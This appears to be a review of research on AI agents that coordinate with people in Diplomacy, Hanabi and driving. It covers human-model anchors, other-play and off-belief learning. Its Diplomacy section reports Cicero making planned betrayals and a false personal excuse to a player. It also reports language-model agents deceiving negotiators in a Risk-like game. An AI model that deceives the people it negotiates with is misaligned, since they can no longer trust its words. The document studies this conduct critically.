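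The players did not know that Cicero was an AI. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether it could pass as human, and they expected people to treat it differently if they knew. In an earlier experiment without talk, some players had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it. During the league games, no player sent a message suggesting that they had noticed, although one voiced a suspicion afterwards.

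### Tactics or talk?

A good score does not show how much the messages contributed, so Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero planned before talking with the orders it finally gave. Talk improved Cicero's coordination. Under the planned orders, about 2.1 support orders per game between Cicero and other players would have matched the supported move, compared with 2.6 under the final orders. People in the same games still coordinated better, averaging 3.5.

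Simulated games gave misleading results. Against six agents that imitated human play, Cicero scored 32% with messages and 14% without. When it sent about four times as many messages, its score rose to 50%, and removing the intents behind the messages did not lower it. The imitation agents had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages usually treat each other well, so frequent messages were enough to make them treat Cicero well. Against six copies of Cicero, the extra messages made no clear difference.

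Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero's communication in 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. This time the people knew that they were playing with an AI. Before each negotiation they entered the orders they intended to give, and they marked every message they sent or received as truthful or a lie. A program extracted the moves mentioned in each message, which allowed the researchers to define two measures:

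- A player breaks a commitment by agreeing to a move and then not ordering it.
- A player persuades another by suggesting a move that the other had not planned but then orders.

| Measure | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Successful persuasion, as a share of attempts | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

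Cicero was half as persuasive as people and broke fewer commitments, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often. They also lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. The study did not measure cooperation separately, but in a survey, around half of the respondents disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, while under a third disagreed when asked about other players.

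Distrust may explain part of this. A person who knows that an AI is playing has less reason to follow a stranger's suggestion, and by the end of a game people could identify Cicero fairly reliably. The league players weren't told that an AI was playing, so Cicero may have persuaded them more often.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. The wins are therefore weaker evidence of superhuman strategy than Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest. Final supply-centre counts are better evidence. Cicero averaged more centres than people did with every country, though the gap ranged from 0.2 as Italy to almost 7 as Austria.

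The researchers also ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could talk. Replacing random messages with meaningful ones gained at most 0.2 supply centres on average, which could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. They conclude that Cicero wins mainly through tactics. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "knows what moves to make" but doesn't react much to what others tell it.

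That conclusion is probably right about where most of Cicero's strength lies, but talk may still be useful. In Brown and colleagues' simulations, an agent that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5% against six talking copies of Cicero, clearly below an equal share of 14.3%. The most direct test would be to have a silent Cicero play with people, but nobody has reported the results of one.

### Did Cicero deceive its allies?

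Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talks to, and Meta's project page presents honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. They base this on Cicero's design, in which messages reflect the orders it plans at that moment. Cicero may still change its plans later or withhold information.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. They argue that a change of mind can't explain the promise, because Cicero planned the betrayal before it made the promise. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a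 ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the criticism, using Cicero as an example of premeditated deception.

The two sides apply different standards. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions. Meta judges a message by whether it matches the current plan. Even by Meta's standard the design has a gap, because Cicero plans only its orders for the current turn. Its messages about later turns come from a model that imitates people, and nothing commits Cicero to the orders they describe. The filter for messages that contradict the plan also caught only 65% of contradictions in a test. In the league, a separate machine handled the conversation with each player. Cicero could therefore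 make incompatible promises to England and Germany without any part of the program having planned a betrayal, which might explain the North Sea case.

The examples refute Meta's claim, quoted by Park and colleagues, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab", unless "intentionally" covers only what the designers planned. The examples do not show how often Cicero deceived people. Wongkamjan and colleagues' figures suggest that Cicero broke fewer promises than people did, but about half of the broken commitments their program flagged were false alarms. The program also checks only specific moves, so it misses false promises of an alliance, which matter most in this dispute.

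The girlfriend story shows why human-like messages may not be honest. A person returning to a game might well say the same thing truthfully. Cicero's language model learned to write what people write, including statements that only a person could truthfully make. The researchers tried to make Cicero more honest partly by departing from human behaviour, excluding turns with likely lies from the data used to label intents.

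### Language-model players since Cicero

Recent agents need much less specialised training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text so that ordinary language models can play the full game. A model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game, and larger models played best. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics in people's and models' messages and relates them to success. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the next board. Its specially trained models did much better when they also received the other players' orders, which an agent in a real game has to predict.

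The closest recent test with people uses a simpler game based on *Risk*, with private negotiation and no binding agreements. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had 40 people play 82 games in total, each against three language-model agents. People won 41.5% of the games. From the same starting positions, a mixed group of models won 22.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest, won 44.6%.

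People were not especially cooperative. They promised to send troops to help a partner in about one in 16 deals, while the mixed group did so in more than one in three. People kept 65% of their agreements, Gemini kept 78%, and the mixed group kept 70%, which is not significantly different from people. An agent that copied these people closely would therefore offer less help than the models did and break more agreements than Gemini.

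But the models could keep agreements and still deceive other players. Their private reasoning showed that Gemini sent a deceptive message in 31% of its negotiations, and the mixed group in 20%. When the researchers told the mixed group to deceive others where necessary, its win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7% in a larger set of games. Training such agents only to win would therefore probably make them less honest.

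## Hanabi: human conventions in a game of hints

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which the whole team shares one score. The rules require every hint to be true, so, unlike in *Diplomacy*, players don't have to decide whether to believe each other. They still misunderstand one another, because a player can know that a hint is true without knowing what to do about it.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5, and the team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5. Players hold their cards facing away from themselves, so they see their partners' hands but not their own. In the two-player game, which most of the research uses, each player holds five cards and does one of three things on each turn:

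- Play a card. It scores a point if it is the next card its colour needs, and otherwise costs the team one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which recovers a hint token.
- Spend a hint token to name a colour or a number and point out every such card in the partner's hand.

The team starts with eight hint tokens. Playing a 5 also recovers one. Players draw a new card after each play or discard, and when the deck runs out, everyone has one more turn. The maximum score is 25, though some shuffles make that impossible to reach. Researchers usually give a team zero if it loses all three lives, however many cards it has played.

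### What a hint adds to its literal meaning

Hints are too scarce to describe every card in full. Forty cards remain after the deal, so the players can make at most 42 plays and discards, including the final turns. A perfect game needs 25 plays, which leaves at most 17 discards and therefore at most 30 hints. Naming the colour and number of 25 cards one at a time would take 50 hints. One hint can cover several cards, but players still have to infer much of what they hold from why their partner chose that hint.

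*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* notes that competitive players learn a published system of rules for hints, the H-Group conventions, and that many of them play on the website hanab.live. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* includes an example from the system's teaching material. The red, green and blue stacks have reached 3, yellow has reached 4 and purple 2. Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is a 4. If Bob can see no other 4s except the one on the yellow stack, nine remain, and six of them are playable. If he played the card based on the literal hint alone, he would lose a life one time in three. Under the H-Group conventions, the hint means that Bob should play the card, so he knows that it is red, green or blue and can play it safely.

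The same hint could mean the opposite on a different card. By convention, players next discard the oldest card they have received no hint about, so a hint about that card may be a warning to keep it.

Agents trained by self-play also develop rules like these, but their rules are arbitrary. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes one agent that named a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card. An agent from a separate training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Such agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with agents from other training runs.

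### Other-play: removing arbitrary choices of colour

The other-play paper begins with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they choose the same lever. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 in training. A stranger who reasons the same way will probably have settled on a different one, so the average score between strangers is only 1/9, or about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one both players can identify without having met.

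Other-play builds this reasoning into training. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that change nothing important. In Hanabi these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. In every training game, each player sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so one player's blue may be the other's green. The agent's policy π then maximises

average over relabellings φ of J(π, φ(π))

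where J is the team's expected score and φ(π) is the same policy with its colours relabelled. A rule such as "blue means discard" no longer helps, because the partner may see a different colour.

The best version of other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 17.65 to 22.07. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with the other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. To reduce the effect of luck, two people played each deck, one with each agent. Teams kept their points if they ran out of lives. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent's teams scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = 0.004).

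But relabelling the colours only removes conventions that depend on which colour is which. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which is just as arbitrary but survives every relabelling. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that the problem is general. Several incompatible policies can all be best by other-play's measure, and the method does not choose between them consistently.

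### Off-belief learning: limiting what an agent reads into a hint

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, instead control how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. The agent learns a policy π₁ on the assumption that everyone followed some fixed policy π₀ up to now and that everyone will follow π₁ from now on. The value of an action is

Q(a) = average over possible hands, given π₀, of (points from a + later points under π₁)

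and π₁ chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where T is a small constant. To estimate Q, the program first trains a network to guess a player's hidden cards as if π₀ had produced the game so far. It then draws a hand from these guesses, simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply, and learns from the result.

The simplest π₀ acts at random. If a random player says that a card is green, the rules guarantee that it is, but the choice of hint reveals nothing else. The agent therefore learns to rely only on literal information. It still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on them.

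That expectation distinguishes the method from training a best response to a random partner. In a small test game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light at no loss, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or take 1 point and end the game.

| Training method | What Alice does | Result with a separately trained Bob |
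|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Uses the light as a code | 10 or −10, about equally often |
| Best response to a random partner | Ends the game | 1 |
| Off-belief learning | Pays to show Bob the pet | 5 |

A best response to a random partner ends the game because a random Bob would guess badly even after seeing the pet.

Off-belief learning can then repeat the process with the new policy as π₀. A level 2 agent interprets hints as if a level 1 agent had given them, so it can infer, for example, that its partner probably pointed out a card because that card was useful. Hu and colleagues prove that the method has exactly one solution for a given π₀ and T in turn-based games, so separate training runs should arrive at the same conventions. They tested the method in two-player Hanabi, including games with a clone of human players.

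| Agent | With itself | With separately trained agents | With a human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 averages almost 21 points with no conventions. The best agents average about 24.5 with copies of themselves, so a shared convention adds only three or four points in Hanabi, while a clash of conventions can lower the score by more than 20.

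Simpler methods can also get agents to agree with one another. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary self-play but gave the agent a larger bonus for acting randomly during training, which discourages it from committing to an arbitrary convention. After training, the agent always takes its most likely action. Increasing the bonus fivefold raised the average score of separately trained agents playing together from 15.45 to 24.45. However, the method does not make agents play like people, and later tests show that this matters.

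### piKL3: a stronger human model and a cautious best response

In 2022, Hu and colleagues used human records instead. Their method, piKL3, adapts the search that Jacob and colleagues had used in chess, Go and Diplomacy. It starts with a clone trained on about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena, a website for casual and serious players. The clone predicted 63.6% of moves in games it had not seen. It averaged 19.72 points when playing with a copy of itself, compared with 15.88 in the human games. Always playing the most likely move helped it outscore the people it learned from, as with the weakest Maia networks in chess.

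To play better while staying human-like, the program next adds search. Before each move, it samples hands it might hold, simulates thousands of continuations with the clone playing both sides, and averages the points to get Q(a) for every legal action a. It then favours actions with higher τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), where the anchor policy τ is the clone. Each player's λ comes from a distribution centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10, so the games include players of different strengths, much like the population of player types in DiL-piKL.

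Generating 250,000 games with this search took 500 graphics processors 42 hours, so Hu and colleagues trained a new network to imitate the games, with λ as an input. This gave them a fast human model with adjustable skill. When the model plays with itself, its average score is 21.81 at λ = 10 and 22.66 at λ = 1.

**A best response that prefers human actions.** The agent then learns to play with this model, whose λ changes from game to game. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of an action by assuming that it will take the highest-valued action on its next turn. In piKL3 it assumes that it will take the action with the highest

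Q(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.1

and it also plays this action. The logarithm is a bonus for actions that people are likely to take. It affects the choice of action but doesn't count as reward, so Q remains an estimate of points.

People sometimes lead the agent into situations that never came up in training, where its network may choose a terrible move. Simulating a few turns ahead often reveals such mistakes. The final agent therefore searches before every move, using the trained best response as its anchor. It sets λ fairly high, at 2, so that it departs from the network's choice only when the search finds a much better move.

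The values of λ are easier to compare when converted to points. Under the formula, an action with a tenth of another's probability under the anchor must be worth λ × log 10 more points to be preferred. This margin is 2.3 to 23 points in the human model, 0.23 in the best response and 4.6 in the search during play. The best response can therefore depart from human habits for a modest gain, while the search during play mostly prevents disasters.

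### Overfitting to the human model

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with an agent trained as an ordinary best response to the original clone, without the bonus for human actions. This agent averaged 23.19 with the clone, though the clone scored only 19.72 with itself. piKL3's best response scored about the same, 22.99 to 23.34, with much stronger partners. Hu and colleagues take this to suggest that the ordinary best response had overfitted, meaning that it had learned to exploit peculiarities of the clone that people don't share.

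In Hanabi, an agent that overfits to the clone can learn a private convention. If the clone happens to play its newest card after a hint that no person would give, the agent can learn to use that hint to get the card played, but the same hint would baffle a human partner.

piKL3's bonus discourages this. If people give a normal hint half the time and the odd one once in a thousand games' worth of similar positions, the odd hint must gain 0.1 × log 500, or about 0.6 points, before the agent prefers it. Training with partners of varied skill also helps, since a trick has to work on all of them.

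The high score alone doesn't prove overfitting, because a good player can raise a weak partner's score legitimately, for example by giving hints that are hard to misread. Testing the agent with a second clone trained on different games, as Carroll and colleagues did in *Overcooked*, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Two tests with people

Hu and colleagues first recruited 56 testers, ranging from people who had just learned the rules to self-described experts. Each played one game with piKL3, one with the ordinary best response and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order was random and there was no chat. The researchers gave everyone random usernames and made the agents pause before moving, to conceal which partners were human.

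| Testers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. They are large because losing the third life reduces a good score to zero.

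The evidence is too weak to establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that piKL3 outperforms human experts when playing with unfamiliar partners. Its lead over the experts is 2.64 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 if the scores are treated as independent. Its lead over the ordinary best response is only 0.45 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Human experts were excellent partners for one another but poor partners for beginners. A convention that works almost perfectly within one community can make its members worse partners for everyone else. For example, an expert who follows the H-Group conventions will give hints that a beginner takes literally, and may read unintended instructions into the beginner's hints. The agents had learned from the mixed population on Board Game Arena, which contains fewer such specialists.

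In the second test, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents, and knew which one they were playing with. They earned 60 cents a point.

| | Ordinary best response | piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% | 31.9% |

The p-values were 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games. These match one-sided tests, which check only whether piKL3 is better. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. Repeated games with the same experts are also not fully independent. The result favours piKL3 but does not establish that it is the better partner. Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test piKL3's three steps separately, so it is unclear which of them helped.

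Both agents scored higher in these repeated games than in single games with experts. The two groups of experts may have differed, but people who play the same agent repeatedly also have time to learn its habits. The second test is therefore less informative about first meetings and more informative about long-term partners.

### A public challenge with artificial humans

Tests like these are expensive and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) created human proxies that any researcher can use. They collected 147,621 games from hanab.live in which the players followed H-Group conventions. Of these, 101,096 were two-player games, which averaged 23.09 points, far above the Board Game Arena average.

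The researchers first trained clones on these games, then improved them with self-play that minimises

(1 − λ) · self-play loss + λ · KL(τ‖π)

where τ is the clone and π the proxy. The clone comes first in the KL term, so the penalty is heavy when the proxy stops doing something that the clone often does. In this formula λ is a share between 0 and 1 and can't be compared with the values in piKL3. The two-player proxies used 0.2 and 0.3.

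The extra training mainly made the agents less likely to lose all their lives. In games with themselves, the two-player clones lost all their lives 11% and 18% of the time, and the finished proxies 0.1% or less. Average scores rose by 3 to 4 points, to 22.55 and 22.97. The three-player clones lost all their lives in two thirds or more of their games, and the proxies in under 0.5%. The proxies were slightly less accurate at predicting human moves, with 63% correct in the two-player game compared with about 67% for the clones. They also closely matched the human records in how often they gave hints and how much they knew about the cards they played.

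To see how much the penalty mattered, Dizdarević and colleagues trained eight more agents from one clone, varying λ. Each agent then played 5,000 games with itself.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Games scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

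The clone predicted 67.4% of moves. After self-play without a penalty, an agent that had started as the clone predicted only half as many, just as agents in Diplomacy drifted away from human play. The agents with λ at 0 and 0.01 also coordinated badly with the clone. With a very strong penalty, the agent kept more of the clone's fatal errors. The best compromise was a λ of around 0.2, where the agent played the most perfect games and never scored zero.

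The proxies probably fail less often than people do. The lowest score in the two-player records is 1, so the data presumably leave out games in which a team lost all its lives, and neither the clones nor the proxies could have learned from the records how experienced players lose. The proxies also do not represent the beginners in the 2022 test. They best represent skilled players who know the H-Group conventions and rarely make a serious mistake.

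### Scores in the challenge

Entrants may use 1,858 of the two-player games. Their agents then play 1,000 games with the proxies, which run on the organisers' server so that nobody can train an agent on them. The organisers tested several methods themselves. The last column shows the cross-entropy loss on human moves, so lower is better.

| Method | Average score | Median | Loss on human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
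| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play, no human data | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-play, no human data | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Self-play with a penalty for leaving the clone | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary self-play, no human data | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – |
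| DeepSeek-R1, rules only | 5.43 | 0 | – |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

The methods that used human data had only about 1,000 games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, chose each move based on a description of the game and played only 100 games.

Off-belief learning beat every method that used the small dataset. But training with a clone raised the score from 10.16 to 19.41, even though the clone played very badly. A human model can evidently be a useful training partner well before it can replace a person. The gap between the top two methods is hard to interpret because off-belief learning used a network with a memory of the game and the best response did not.

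When the clone was trained on the full dataset instead, a best response to it averaged 22.59 with the proxies, almost equal to the 22.76 that the proxies score with themselves. This suggests that overfitting was not a serious problem, at least with plentiful data from players who share a convention. However, the proxies also began as clones of the same games and may share some of the training clone's quirks, so play with people might reveal weaknesses that play with the proxies does not.

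### Why the loss doesn't measure a partner model

The clone has the lowest loss and the lowest score in the table, while the best response to a clone has a very high loss and the second-highest score. This doesn't show that predicting people is useless for cooperating with them, because the loss treats each agent's own policy as its prediction of what a person would do. It doesn't measure what the agent expects its partner to do.

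A good partner often has reason to act differently from a typical person. It may have found a better move, or it may always choose the same one of several equally good moves. The best response to the clone matched the human move in only a quarter of cases, and its policy gave almost no probability to many of the human moves it missed, which greatly increases the loss. The agent had learned its policy by playing with a model of people, so its success depended on human behaviour that can't be seen in its own moves. To measure what it had learned about its partner, researchers would have to train a separate output to predict the partner's next move, or test whether the agent's estimates of future points are right.

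The clone scores low for a different reason. As in *Overcooked*, the average loss gives little weight to the few actions that matter most, which here are the mistakes that end games. Suppose each agent has 33 turns, its partner never errs, and each wrong play loses a life. An agent that makes a wrong play on 1% of its turns loses all three lives in fewer than one game in 200, while one that does so on 10% loses them in about two games in three. Both agents could predict most human moves equally well.

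### Conventions learned from a written description

By November 2026, language models had improved greatly on DeepSeek-R1's results. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, a model writes a program that plays Hanabi, tests it in self-play and revises it for up to two hours. Some models also received the beginner-level H-Group conventions in writing. The finished programs played with the challenge's proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that hobbyists wrote to follow those conventions.

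| Agent | With separately made agents of its kind | With the proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy self-play | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's program, conventions given | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

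The proxies averaged 23.80 when paired with themselves in this test and 22.76 in the 2025 results, so scores from the two years are not strictly comparable.

High-entropy agents, developed by Forkel and colleagues, agree almost perfectly with one another but play badly with both human-like partners. Agreement between artificial agents is therefore poor evidence that people will understand them. Agents trained with off-belief learning play well with the proxies but not with Will-Hanabi. One likely reason is that the proxies use the whole history of the game and can adjust when a partner seems to follow different rules, while Will-Hanabi keeps interpreting hints by its own rules.

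The method in the last row is high-entropy self-play with an added penalty when the agent gives a low probability to the move that GPT-6 Astra's program would make. The program serves as an anchor, although it comes from a written description rather than from recorded games. The anchor raised the score with the proxies by ten points and lowered the score among the agents themselves by only 0.3. The main weakness of high-entropy self-play was that it didn't teach agents which conventions people use.

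Written conventions improved the score of Fable's program with Will-Hanabi by more than five points, but its average score with the proxies was about a point lower. The proxies learned from players who mix simple and advanced conventions, so a program that follows the beginners' rules too closely may misread the proxies. The four models tested already knew something about the conventions, earning 83% to 89% of the available points when asked to explain them from memory.

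The advantage of shared conventions is clearest in the finesse, a move for three or more players. One player hints at a card that can't be played yet. The next player infers that they hold the missing card and plays it without a hint about it, which makes the hinted card playable. In three-player games, high-entropy agents and programs written without the conventions never completed a finesse. GPT-6 Astra's programs written with the conventions completed 32% of the available finesses, and the agents trained with those programs as anchors completed 45%, close to Will-Hanabi's 48%. No people took part in these games, and Dizdarević and colleagues had also left games between people and the proxies for future work.

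## Driving: how much human data keeps a self-taught driver compatible with others

Drivers, like Hanabi players paired with strangers, have to coordinate with people they have never met. Traffic law supplies some of the conventions, but drivers learn others from experience, such as how much room to leave and when to give way. Drivers also have their own destinations, so their interests only partly overlap. Simulated driving data is now much easier to obtain than recordings of human driving, so researchers want to know how little human data an agent needs to coordinate with human drivers.

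Most of the human data comes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which the driverless taxi company Waymo recorded in several US cities. Its training set has about 500,000 nine-second scenes, each with a road map and the movements of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

### What a reward for arriving safely leaves open

Suppose a simulated car earns +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the car could collect this reward by driving in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Self-play doesn't rule this out, because the other cars are copies of the same driver and share its habits. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) notes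 that copies may also drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow.

The reward also encourages haste. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and in the 2026 experiments a reward lost 1% of its value with each step of a tenth of a second. Agents trained without human data finished their trips in 38 steps on average, and agents anchored to human driving took 64. Arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸, or 0.68, and arriving after 64 is worth 0.53. That difference would justify an added crash risk of roughly 10%, even if every crash also lost the agent its +1 for arriving, and few people would accept that risk to save 2.6 seconds.

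### Copying half a million scenes

One remedy is to copy people instead of using a reward. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) models driving much as a language model models text. Recorded movements are cut into half-second pieces, and similar pieces are grouped into a fixed vocabulary. A network then predicts each road user's next piece from its earlier ones, the map and the movements of its neighbours. The network is trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, so SMART is a large behavioural clone.

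Errors compound when a clone drives. A small mistake puts the car slightly off any recorded path, where the next prediction is a little worse, and after a few seconds the car may be off the road. To counter this, Wu and colleagues sometimes replace the correct piece with a similar one during training, so that the network learns to continue from a slightly wrong position. Other researchers later fine-tuned SMART on its own simulated drives. That version, trained on all 500,000 scenes, is the main imitation baseline in the 2026 comparison below.

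### Writing the conventions into the reward

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used no human driving data. Its simulator, GIGAFLOW, produced 1.6 billion km of self-play, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The reward has nine terms, including ones for collisions, comfort, lane position, reversing and red lights. The weights on these terms vary at random between agents, so cautious drivers share the road with some that run red lights and a few that drive against the traffic. No agent can see another's weights, so each has to be ready for all of these driving styles.

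The resulting policy beat specialised programs on three driving benchmarks. In a long simulation with every car set to drive safely, it averaged over 3 million km between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers. But all the simulated cars followed the same policy, so the 3 million km figure is a self-play score and, as in Hanabi, is weak evidence of how the policy would do with people.

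The researchers call their reward "minimalistic", while Cornelisse and colleagues regard its nine terms as laboriously hand-tuned. Some details support the second view. For example, red lights in GIGAFLOW never last more than ten seconds, because the agents discount future rewards and a longer wait would give them an incentive to drive through.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried the same approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put the policy in a real car. Their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had much less training, so it is unsurprising that they scored about 30 on a benchmark where GIGAFLOW scored 93. The particular failures are more informative:

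- The reward penalised crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars swerved into the oncoming lane to get round it.
- In 63 tests, a car on a side road and a car on the main road were on course to collide. None of them crashed, but in 59% of the tests the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the lines that tell side-road traffic to yield changed the outcome only once.
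- The cars stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing.

The second failure is that the cars reliably settled who goes first, but by a different convention from the one people in Tartu follow. Pulling out in front of main-road traffic is dangerous among human drivers, who may not stop as the car's copies do. Sisask and colleagues had given no reward for yielding, partly because they had not found a general way to compute whether a car had yielded. They suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

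### Self-play with an anchor

Cornelisse and Vinitsky combined human driving data with self-play in 2024. They trained a clone τ on 200 scenes, or 30 minutes of human driving, and then trained a policy π through self-play, with a penalty of λ·KL(τ‖π) for departing from the clone. The only reward was for reaching the destination. They tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes, where an agent controlled one car while the rest of the traffic replayed its recorded movements.

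| Agent | Reached its goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Self-play | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the anchor | 76.3% | 14.7% |
| Training among replayed cars, with the anchor | 72.7% | 11.4% |

The anchor nearly halved the collisions, but the agents still collided about as often as the clone. These rates are very high, partly because the simulator was so slow that five days of training gave the agents only 140 million steps in the same 200 scenes.

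Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a stronger anchor, a fine-tuned model of the SMART type that sees the whole scene. It can give a sensible prediction even when self-play has moved the cars away from their recorded paths. Their penalty was KL(π‖τ), the opposite order. They also tried rewarding the agent directly with log τ(a) for each action a, which did little for realism by itself. The two are closely related, because

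KL(π‖τ) = −Σ π(a) log τ(a) − H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how varied its actions are. The direct reward covers only the first term, so an agent maximises it by always taking the most popular action. The entropy term preserves some of the variety found among real drivers.

The quality of the anchor mattered little. On Waymo's realism score, which measures how closely simulated traffic matches recordings, an agent trained with an anchor that scored only 0.64 still scored 0.73. Agents with the best anchors scored only slightly higher. If a mediocre anchor is good enough, a small amount of human data may be enough to train one.

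### The 2026 method

Cornelisse and colleagues tested this by varying the amount of human driving data. They trained four clones on 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 scenes, or about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. From each scene they used only the path of the Waymo car, which an expert was driving by hand. For every tenth of a second, they calculated the forward movement, sideways movement and turning that would take a simulated car from one recorded position to the next. Each clone learned to predict these actions from what the driver could observe, and they then froze it as an anchor.

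The self-play policy π starts from random behaviour and controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a scene, up to 32 in all. It earns +1 for coming within two metres of the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training minimises

L(π) = L_PPO(π) + λ · E[KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π(·|o))], with λ = 0.075

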